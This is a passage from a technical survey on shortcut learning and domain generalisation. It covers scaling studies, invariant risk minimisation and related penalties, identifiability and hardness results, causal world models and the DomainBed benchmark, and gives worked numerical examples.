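Wald and colleagues show that there are settings in which three things hold together, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A particular algorithm that does not fit every example finds a classifier with a low error in every target domain.
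- Some classifier fits every training example with a clear margin.
- Any algorithm that fits every training example with a margin above a chosen threshold $\gamma$ returns a classifier with a worst-case error of at least 50%.

The invariant classifier $w = \mu_c$ can fit all the training data in these settings, but it is difficult to find. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions that the algorithm can infer only from combinations of the training examples. To fit every example with a margin, such a combination has to give considerable weight to examples from the domain where the spurious signal is strong, so it includes that signal along with the core one.

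The result is more general than that of Sagawa and colleagues because it covers every fitting method, including those that know which domain each example came from. Its assumptions are still restrictive. It requires linear classifiers, Gaussian noise and, generally, a core signal that is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. It also requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sample sizes in the two domains. With 1,000 examples from each, $\theta_2$ must be above about $-0.01$ even at the largest margin threshold $\gamma$ that the theorem allows, so the spurious signal can disappear in the second domain but not clearly reverse. To allow a full reversal, the first domain would need about 4,600 times as many examples as the second, although the constants in the proof may not be tight. Wald and colleagues believe that the result extends to nonlinear classifiers,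 but leave this to future work.

The algorithm that succeeds first uses half the data to fit a separate classifier for each domain. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining these classifiers, under the constraint that positive examples receive the same average score in both domains. If $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the two classifiers approximate $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. Weights of $-0.5$ and 1 cancel the spurious direction and leave $0.5\mu_c$. The constraint works because two weights are too few to fit every example.

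On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues added a penalty for missing waterbirds at different rates on the two backgrounds. With ordinary logistic regression, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 random features, when the model began to fit all the training data. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference in miss rates by an average of 20% in relative terms, regardless of the number of features.

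The theorem assumes that the model fits all the data. It does not cover a model that stops training before it fits every example, even if that model has many parameters.

### Model size and data in vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 public models from 16 families. These models learn from pairs of images and captions, and can then classify a new image without further training by comparing it with short descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training data sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs.

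The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image places a car on an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so the model can use the background or the object as a shortcut. The table shows rank correlations across all the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
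|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also found 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the network that processes the image. Comparing every smaller model with every larger one in the same set gave 26 pairs. On average, the larger model was 2.63 percentage points better on ImageNet, but 0.56 points worse on CelebA and 4.22 points worse on UrbanCars. Recalculating the UrbanCars average from the individual accuracies confirms that these are not relative changes.

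The drop on UrbanCars is much less consistent than the gain on ImageNet. The larger model was better in 25 of the 26 pairs on ImageNet, while on UrbanCars it was better in 12, worse in 13 and equal in one. The pairs overlap, since a set with four sizes contributes six of them. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives a mean change of $-10.8$ points, but most of this comes from the five sets trained on WebLI, a Google data set, which all lost between 4.8 and 32 points. Of the other six sets, four gained between 5.6 and 7.6 points, one did not change and one lost 45.6. The models in that last set processed images at a high resolution, and at a lower resolution the same increase in size brought a gain of 5.9 points. The comparisons show that size alone does not reliably help on UrbanCars, but they are weak evidence that it generally does harm.

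The researchers also split the UrbanCars images by whether the surroundings matched the car. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlations between the amount of training data and accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models did better mainly where the surroundings helped, while models trained on more data did better in both cases. But these correlations come from the full collection of models, so other differences between the models may contribute.

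The effect of curation, meaning the selection of better image-caption pairs, is also hard to isolate. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the averages do not hold the architecture fixed. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which are filtered and unfiltered versions from the same source, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, though on CelebA the filtered version led by 81.1% to 52.7%. In seven comparisons that varied only the training data, larger and curated data sets tended to give better worst-group accuracy.

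The choice of descriptions also affected the results. When the researchers used 80 general templates instead of their own prompts, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was 0.49.

### Depth and shortcut saturation

*When Data Imbalance Helps* tested small transformers with one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads (the parts that select which inputs to combine). The networks had to classify whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. This shortcut was always wrong in the test set, and a run counted as a success if the network ever classified all 2,048 test examples correctly. The table gives the share of 30 random seeds that succeeded.

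| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

In the paper's proposed explanation, shortcut saturation, the network soon becomes confident on the examples where the shortcut is right, as in gradient starvation. The exceptions, where the shortcut is wrong, then dominate the gradient and can push a capable network towards the true rule. Near the end of training, the gradient from exceptions was about 9 times as large as that from the other examples in one-layer, one-head networks and 17 times as large in two-layer, two-head ones. The paper suggests that a second layer lets the network learn the true rule while it still has the shortcut, whereas in a single layer the two rules compete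 for the same parameters.

Measurements of attention fit this account. Among two-layer, two-head networks trained at 90%, the successful ones ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, while the failed ones ended with 62%. But the paper reports no intervention on the gradients or the attention, so it cannot show that saturation caused the success. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of depth, because adding a layer adds parameters.

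The networks behind the 0% in the balanced column failed because they never learned to compute the sum reliably. A shortcut that is right half the time contains no information about the label, and these networks did not develop a strong shortcut. With numbers from 0 to 10, which make the task easier, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded with all ten seeds at every ratio. The failure to learn the sum need not contradict the success of subsampling on CelebA, where a network can learn hair colour from a small balanced sample.

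Success was often temporary when weight decay was stronger. At 90%, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached perfect test accuracy at some point, but 15 of them later fell back towards the shortcut.

Deeper networks did not do better on every task. In one variant, the label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder when the largest number was divided by three. One-layer, one-head networks succeeded with up to 50% of seeds, while two-layer networks succeeded with at most 27%. The paper does not explain this reversal.

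### Language models and reward models

Two studies from 2025 varied the size of language models while keeping the task's training data fixed. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. They started from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums. Some of their tests paired a good answer with one that was well written but off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong, so writing quality was a spurious feature. The loss on these tests fell steadily as models and training data grew.

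Model size made no clear difference on tests of subjective preference. Wang, Lin and colleagues think this is partly because some of these tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers, while the larger reward models had become more neutral about style. A model that relies less on style can therefore score higher on one test and lower on another. The study also does not establish how much of the benefit came from pretraining, since the larger models may have learned more about factual errors before they saw any preference data.

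Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They invented profiles of 20,000 people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They pretrained GPT-2-style models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on half of the profiles, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in that half and to say "I don't know" about others.

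As $\rho$ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about known people and refused fewer questions about strangers. Larger models had both problems too. If the correlation continues to hold, a stranger's surname is evidence about the attribute, so guessing from it can lower the prediction loss. But fine-tuning trained the models to refuse these questions rather than make the best guess.

### Conflicts between the results

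Larger reward models did better on misleading answers, while larger reweighted image classifiers did worse on exceptions to the shortcut. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the large image classifiers fitted every training example, whereas the reward models were trained on each pair of answers only once. The reward models therefore had much less opportunity to memorise exceptions, so the arguments of Sagawa and Wald do not obviously apply to them.

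Memorisation also has a different role in the experiment with invented people. A model that memorises an exceptional photograph does so instead of learning a rule that would work on new images. When an invented person's surname is misleading, no general rule gives the birth city, so the model has to memorise that person to answer correctly. This may explain why the two language studies disagree about size, but they also differ in pretraining, and their ranges of model size do not overlap.

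Results sometimes conflict even when the measure and the setting stay the same. On UrbanCars, larger models lost accuracy in every set of models trained on WebLI but gained in most of the others. In the transformer experiments, a second layer improved results on odd and even sums but worsened them on one of the tasks based on remainders after division by three. Parameter count and depth therefore do not predict reliance on shortcuts without knowledge of the data and of how hard the core feature is to learn.

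## Adding invariance constraints to the loss

Since using a larger model does not reliably remove its reliance on a shortcut, many methods change the training objective. They need information that pooled, labelled examples do not contain. Some use pairs of inputs that differ only in spurious features, some use the domain each example came from, and some assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. The model class matters in every case because a constraint can only select among the functions in that class.

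### Pairs that differ only in spurious features

Suppose that someone cuts a cow out of a photograph and pastes it onto a beach. The old and new images share their core factors, so a causally invariant predictor must give them the same output. Zhang and colleagues call such images a contrastive pair. With a collection of pairs $(x, \tilde x)$, training can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^s}\big[-\log \hat P(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\big[r(x, \tilde x)\big]$$

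where $r$ measures how differently the network treats the two images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Methods vary in where they measure the difference. Let $h_u(x)$, the activation of unit $u$ in the last hidden layer, be a learned feature, and let $w_{uy}$ be the weight from that unit to class $y$. The class's score, or logit, is $z_y(x) = \sum_u w_{uy} h_u(x)$, and the network converts the logits into probabilities.

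| What the penalty matches | Penalty on one pair |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | $\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \hat P(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$ |
| Logits | $\sum_y \big(z_y(x) - z_y(\tilde x)\big)^2$ |
| Features | $\sum_u \big(h_u(x) - h_u(\tilde x)\big)^2$ |
| Contributions to the true class's logit | $\sum_u w_{uy}^2\big(h_u(x) - h_u(\tilde x)\big)^2$ |

The last penalty, logit attribution matching, comes from *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023). To compare it with feature matching, suppose a small network has one unit that responds to the animal's shape and another that responds to the landscape. On one pair, the shape unit stays at 2 while the landscape unit falls from 3 to $-1$. If the landscape unit has a weight of 0.5 in the logit for "cow", logit attribution matching gives a penalty of $0.5^2 \times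 4^2 = 4$, and setting that weight to zero removes it. Feature matching gives a penalty of 16 whatever the weight is, so it pushes the network to stop representing the landscape even if no logit depends on it.

Logit matching can miss a dependence on the landscape. If two units change but their effects on the logit cancel, its penalty is zero, even though a different landscape might change only one of them. The contribution penalty includes both changes.

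Matching contributions also doesn't constrain the logits of the other classes. This helps when a new background removes a second animal in the original picture. To test this, the researchers added a small image of another animal to each camera-trap photograph. Adding photographs with replaced backgrounds to the training set gave a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over species) of 28.2 at new sites. Matching contributions raised it to 29.8, while matching all probabilities, logits or features lowered it to between 23.9 and 26.3.

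### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on the model class. In the tied version of the core-copy example, $S$ always equals $AB$ in the source domain, so every predictor $f_a = a\,AB + (0.5-a)\,S$ has the same loss. One pair, $(A,B,S) = (1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, is enough to break the tie. The two outputs differ by $1-2a$, so a penalty on the squared difference is zero only for the invariant predictor, $a = 0.5$. An unrestricted model can give equal outputs on this pair and still use the cue for the other three values of $(A,B)$, so it needs a pair for each of the four.

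In the label-copy example, the penalty also has to compete with the loss. Among predictors of the form $a\,AB + b\,S$, the squared output difference on a pair is $4b^2$, and the minimiser has

$$b = \frac{0.6}{0.84 + 4\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on the cue falls from 0.714 to 0.124, and the predicted class follows $AB$ instead of $S$. The weight reaches zero only in the limit of infinite $\lambda$.

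Pairs of photographs with different landscapes do not directly constrain how the network treats lighting. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that these methods depend on pairs that cover enough of both the core and non-core factors. The quality of the pairs matters too. *Consistency Regularization* includes tests on ImageNet-9 using images of objects on random backgrounds. ERM reached 83.3% accuracy. Contribution matching reached 88.1% when the objects in about 5% of the training images were carefully cut out, but 85.9% when they were cut out with rectangular boxes, which keep some of the background. Careful pairs for every training image gave 90.4%.

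Much of the benefit comes from the altered images themselves. The average score over five data sets was 71.4 with ERM, 78.7 when the researchers only added the altered images to the training set, and 81.1 when they also matched contributions.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Zhang and colleagues note that several source domains are usually easier to obtain than many good pairs, but contain weaker information. Methods that compare domains enforce conditions that, under certain assumptions, follow from causal invariance, but meeting these conditions does not guarantee causal invariance.

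The best-known of these methods is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ for the risk in source domain $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

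The constraint means that no other classifier on top of $\Phi$ would do better in any source domain. In the label-copy example with two source domains, the cue might agree with the label 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. If $\Phi$ extracts only $S$, the best predictor is $0.8S$ in the first domain and $0.6S$ in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If $\Phi$ extracts $AB$, the best predictor is $0.5AB$ in both.

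IRM cannot make up for a model class that lacks the core relation. If the class contains only functions linear in $A$, $B$ and $S$, only the constant zero satisfies the constraint, so IRM removes the shortcut but leaves a useless predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. The label is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise, and the input is a linear mixture of core and spurious features from which a linear map can recover the core ones. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of $\Phi$, roughly the number of separate features it keeps. If there are more than

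$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different source domains, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all domains in the model. With ten inputs, this requires more than 19 domains for $r = 1$ and more than seven for $r = 5$. Splitting one data set at random adds nothing, because the halves have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the requirement pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments. They tried to extend the guarantee to nonlinear models but could not.

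### The practical penalty

The IRM constraint contains an optimisation problem for each domain, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler objective called IRMv1:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the output. The penalty is positive if a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in some domain. For squared loss, the derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$ is $2\,(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. It is zero in both domains for $0.5AB$. For $0.7S$ it is $-0.14$ in the domain with the more reliable cue and $+0.14$ in the other, so the penalty is positive.

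The distance between the domains' best classifiers is a less suitable penalty because it jumps at the invariant solution. If $\Phi$ gives the cue any nonzero weight, however small, a classifier can compensate with a correspondingly large weight, but it cannot do so when the weight in $\Phi$ is exactly zero.

### Shortcuts that satisfy the constraint

Checking one multiplier is a weaker test than comparing all classifiers. Kamath and colleagues showed that this can matter even in their small problem with one core bit and one spurious bit. Let the core bit $Z$ have correlation $\gamma$ with the label and the cue $S$ correlation $\rho_e$ in domain $e$, with independent errors. For a predictor $aZ + bS$ and squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero if

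$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\,\gamma\rho_e = a\gamma + b\rho_e$$

in every source domain. If $\rho_e$ varies, this requires either $b = 0$ or $a = 1/(2\gamma)$. The case $b = 0$ gives the constant zero and the core predictor $\gamma Z$. The other case gives $b^2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4\gamma^2}$, which has non-zero solutions when $\gamma$ is above 0.71, meaning that the core bit is right more than about 85% of the time.

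For example, suppose the core bit is right 90% of the time, and the cue is right 80% of the time in one source domain, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the target domain.

| Predictor | IRMv1 penalty | Mean source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only: $0.80Z$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ERM: $0.69Z + 0.25S$ | Positive | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Non-invariant solution: $0.63Z + 0.33S$ | 0 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

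With a strong penalty, IRMv1 selects the last predictor, which uses the cue more than ERM does. All three predictors classify by the core bit, so the extra error comes from their confidence, not from wrong classes. Adding more domains of this kind would not help, because $\rho_e$ cancels from the equation. The linear guarantee does not apply here because the domains differ only in the reliability of one cue. The problem does not arise in the label-copy example because its $\gamma$ is only 0.5.

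Even the full IRM constraint can allow a shortcut if there are too few source domains. Suppose that two cues average $3y$ and $y$ in one source domain and $y$ and $3y$ in the other, where $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$, with the same Gaussian noise throughout. Their sum averages $4y$ in both, so its relation to the label looks stable. In a target domain where both cues average $-2y$, a classifier based on the sum is usually wrong.

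*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a general version for Gaussian features. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to exclude the spurious features only if there are more source domains than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer domains, some predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower loss than the invariant one. Photographs vary in so many ways that it is hard to get enough domains.

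The problem is worse with a nonlinear model class. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all source inputs, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. On target domains far enough from the sources, it matches the ERM predictor almost everywhere. If the class is flexible enough to contain such a predictor, the source data cannot rule it out.

### Near-zero training loss

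A flexible network can also satisfy the penalty by fitting every training example. For cross-entropy, an example with margin $m$ contributes

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^m}$$

to the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. This is about $-0.033$ at a margin of 5 and $-0.0005$ at a margin of 10. If all the margins are large, the penalty nearly vanishes in every domain, whatever features produced the margins. The full constraint is then almost satisfied too, because the loss is already close to zero and no other classifier could lower it much further.

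A network could reach this point by using the background for most images and memorising the cows on beaches. Wald and colleagues' interpolation theorem shows that, in some settings, no method that fits every example with a margin can avoid the shortcut.

Memorisation isn't always necessary to satisfy the IRM constraint. In the two-feature problem, every classifier with $w_c > |w_s|$ makes no errors in any source domain. Ahuja and colleagues show that all these classifiers also satisfy the constraint under 0-1 loss.

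### Adding an information bottleneck

To break such ties, the information bottleneck of Ahuja and colleagues selects, among the invariant predictors with a sufficiently low risk, the one whose output has the least entropy:

$$\min_f \sum_e h^e(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e R^e(f) \le r_{\max}, \quad f \text{ satisfies the IRM constraint}$$

Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the output in domain $e$, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of source domains, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable average risk. The aim is to keep only what is needed to predict the label.

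Suppose the core feature and the cue are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. A classifier that gives them different non-zero weights can produce four scores, with an entropy of 1.47 bits. A classifier that uses only the core feature produces two scores, with an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier that uses only the cue also has a score entropy of 1 bit, but it makes errors, so the risk limit excludes it.

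For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the bottleneck succeeds even when the cue takes new values in the target domain. The core features must be fully informative, separate the classes with a gap, and take no new values in the target domain. The cue must be a linear function of the core features plus bounded, continuous noise. The tied core-copy example shows why the noise is essential. Without it, every $f_a$ has the same output on the source domain and therefore the same entropy, so the bottleneck does not favour any of them.

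The bottleneck alone is not enough if the core features are partially informative. In the label-copy example, the rules "output $AB$" and "output $S$" both have an entropy of 1 bit, and the cue predicts the source labels better, so excluding the cue requires the invariance constraint. Ahuja and colleagues also describe a problem that needs both the bottleneck and the constraint, because one cue copies the core feature and another copies the label. They recommend using both when nobody knows whether the core features are fully informative.

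In practice they penalise the variance of the output, which is easier to compute than its entropy. The table gives error rates on two of their synthetic classification tasks, where a model trained without spurious correlations had an error of at most 1%.

| Core features | Source domains | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
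| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The results mostly follow the theory, although those in the last row varied by almost 20 percentage points between runs. The exception is the combined method with six domains and fully informative features, which did little better than IRM alone even though its theorem covers this case. Training with the practical penalties evidently did not reach the solution the theorem describes.

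The bottleneck can also speed up learning. For the two-bit problem with exponential loss, Ahuja and colleagues calculate how long gradient descent with the bottleneck takes to reduce the cue's weight to 0.1% of the core feature's weight. After the same time, the cue's weight under plain ERM is still at least 9% of the core feature's.

### Using a weak model to find the shortcut

Some methods need neither pairs nor domain labels. They assume a low-capacity model will learn the shortcut and miss the core feature. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer train a low-capacity and a high-capacity model together, then use only the high-capacity one for predictions. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2021), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues train the low-capacity model first, then freeze it while training the main model.

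Sanh and colleagues combine the models as a product of experts:

$$\hat P(y \mid x) \propto \hat P_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)\;\hat P_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)$$

For two classes, this adds the two models' log-odds. If the weak model already predicts an example confidently and correctly, the main model has little left to learn from it. Examples the weak model gets wrong have much more influence on the main model.

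The label-copy example is a best case for the method. A weak logistic regression on $A$, $B$ and $S$ cannot compute $AB$, so it learns the log-odds $2.20S$. The correct log-odds for the source domain are $1.10AB + 2.20S$. An unrestricted main model therefore learns the difference, $1.10AB$, which is invariant and 75% accurate in both domains. ERM with the same unrestricted class predicts according to the cue $S$.

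In the core-copy example, the method overcorrects. The weak model learns $0.85S$, but the correct log-odds are $1.10AB$, so the main model learns $1.10AB - 0.85S$. Its predicted class still depends only on $AB$, but its confidence now also depends on $S$, which ERM would not have used.

The method fails badly when the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. Suppose the core feature $C$ is a single input that is right 75% of the time, while the shortcut is a product $PQ$ that is right 70% of the time in the source domain. Their errors are independent given the label. ERM with an unrestricted class learns $1.10C + 0.85PQ$ and classifies by $C$. But a linear weak model learns $1.10C$ and leaves only $0.85PQ$ for the main model. If the shortcut is right 30% of the time in the target domain, the main model's accuracy there is 30%, compared with 75% for ERM. This mistake can't be detected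 from the source data, because the method identifies spurious features only by how easy they are to learn.

### What invariance can identify

Peters and colleagues looked for invariant sets of measured variables. A set is invariant if the label's distribution given those variables is the same in every domain. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) works out which sets are invariant. If no domain changes how the label arises from its direct causes, the invariant sets include every set that contains all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects.

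In the core-copy example, the direct causes are $A$ and $B$. The cue $S$ is not an effect of the label, so $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, B, S\}$ are both invariant. Including $S$ does not harm a model that can compute $AB$, but a linear model would still use the cue.

Patel proves that the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set under two further conditions. The label's distribution given a set of variables must change across domains if the set contains an effect of the label, and also if it omits a direct cause. The core-copy example violates the second condition if only the cue's reliability changes. Since $A$ and $B$ remain fair coins, $A$ alone never helps predict the label, so $\{A\}$ is invariant, and so is the empty set. Adding a source domain in which each coin lands $+1$ 80% of the time would fix this. The average label there is 0.18 instead of zero, which rules out the empty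 set, and either coin alone now helps predict the label, which rules out $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

Finite data make these sets hard to find. In simulations with 1,000 variables and four direct causes, Patel's procedure recovered the exact set in 38% of runs at a sample size of 2,000. A more cautious rule, which keeps only the variables common to all accepted sets, selected no false causes but found only 41% of the true ones. Two natural tests of a single set wrongly rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of runs on linear data, compared with an intended 5%. Patel instead chose a test with an error rate of 6% to 9%. The recovery experiment had only eight runs, and all the data were synthetic.

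### The computational cost of finding invariant features

Even when there is enough data to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems where an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples but no polynomial-time algorithm can, provided that a hardness assumption is true.

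Each input has many coordinates $Z$, and the label depends on them only through one hidden combination $v^\top Z$ with few non-zero weights. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find $v$ in such data. Zhou and colleagues then add a cue

$$W = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}$$

whose strength $\mu_e$ differs between domains. The invariant direction uses $v$ and ignores $W$. Any efficient algorithm that recovered it approximately would also solve the problem assumed to be hard. Two domains are enough for the construction.

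The assumption resembles well-known conjectures about finding hidden structure in random data, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them. In their construction, the covariance between the cue $W$ and the label changes visibly between domains, so an algorithm could easily detect and discard $W$. It would still have to find $v$ to learn the core relation, and this is the difficult step. The theorem therefore shows that identifying the cue as spurious does not necessarily make the core feature learnable.

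For a linear Gaussian model with $d$ inputs and $k$ core dimensions, Zhou and colleagues also derive how many examples each domain needs, setting computation aside:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ measures how much the domains differ in the relation between cues and label. Halving that difference quadruples the number of examples, so a few very different domains can be more useful than many similar ones. The formula assumes that the domains vary along every spurious direction.

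Simulations with 20 inputs, four of them core, showed the same pattern. As $\delta$ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features the method found rose from 20% to 100%. The best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These simulations did not use the hardness theorem's construction, so they illustrate the gap but do not test the assumption. Zhou and colleagues also list structures that make the problem tractable, such as cues whose correlations with the label clearly vary while the core features' correlations with it stay constant.

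### From low regret to a causal model

The methods described so far use invariance to get good predictions in new domains. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result in the opposite direction. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a broad enough set of domain shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to the task.

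Regret is the gap between the expected payoff of the agent's decision and that of the best possible decision in the same domain. The theorem covers shifts that intervene on individual variables and random mixtures of these shifts. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies and may use a different policy for each. Its decisions must not affect the variables that determine the payoff, as in ordinary prediction, and the best decision must depend on the domain. For almost all causal models that meet these conditions, zero regret determines the causal graph and its probabilities exactly. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed graph may miss weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

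The proof looks for mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose that the agent bets on the label in one of the two small examples and wins one point if it is right. Someone sets $A$, $B$ and $S$ to $+1$. With probability $q$ the label then arises in the usual way, and with probability $1-q$ the same person sets it to $-1$. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the label is $+1$ when it arises in the usual way. The overall probability of $+1$ is $pq$, so an optimal agent switches its bet at

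$$q^* = \frac{1}{2p}$$

If the switch occurs at $q^* = 0.667$, then $p$, the strength of the causal relation between $AB$ and the label, is $0.75$. An observer can calculate $p$ from the agent's bets alone, and can use mixtures of other interventions to find the remaining probabilities and the causal links.

Low regret in this sense is a stricter requirement than causal invariance. In the label-copy example, an invariant predictor ignores the cue, but an agent with low regret would use the cue where it is reliable and invert it where it is misleading.

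Low loss on one domain is a much weaker condition than low regret across many shifts. Suppose a binary cue and a label agree 90% of the time, and both values are equally common. The cue might cause the label, or the label might cause the cue. Both models produce the same data, so they have the same lowest-loss predictor. But if someone sets the cue to $+1$, the label is $+1$ with probability 0.9 if the cue causes the label, and 0.5 if the label causes the cue. A predictor can therefore have the lowest possible loss on the original domain without containing any information about which model is correct. An agent with low regret under interventions on both variables must behave differently in the two cases.

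## How invariant and unconstrained predictors perform in new domains

An agent with low regret uses a cue wherever the cue is reliable, so in many domains it beats a predictor that always ignores the cue. Whether an invariant predictor does better than an ordinary one therefore depends on the aim, which may be invariance itself, the lowest loss in the worst domain of some family, or the highest accuracy in the domains where people use the model.

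These aims lead to different predictors in the label-copy example, where the cue $S$ is right 90% of the time in the source domain and the core feature $AB$ is right 75% of the time in every domain. The table gives squared errors in target domains that differ in how often the cue is right.

| Predictor | Cue right 90% | 80% | 70% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.71S + 0.21AB$ (lowest source loss) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
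| $0.49S + 0.35AB$ | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| $0.5AB$ (invariant) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The invariant predictor does better only when the shift is fairly large. If the cue's reliability falls to 80%, the source minimiser is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the invariant predictor. The source minimiser also has lower squared error until the cue's reliability drops to about 73%.

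The best worst-case predictor also depends on how unreliable the cue can become. If the cue is right at least 80% of the time in every domain, the predictor in the middle row has the lowest worst-case error, 0.53, although it uses the cue heavily. The invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error only if the family includes a domain where the cue is useless.

### The DomainBed benchmark

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, but had tested them on different data sets and tuned them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets, including Colored MNIST and the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. Each data set has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.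 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain.

They paid particular attention to how a researcher chooses settings such as the learning rate or the weight of an invariance penalty. In ordinary machine learning, held-out data from the same domain settle this, but here nobody has data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they tried three rules:

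- Source validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out picks the settings that work best on average when each source domain in turn is missing from training.
- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the target domain. This is not a valid benchmark procedure, but it shows what better selection could achieve.

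They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and target domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Selection rule | ERM, all data sets | IRM, all data sets | Best method, all data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
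| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
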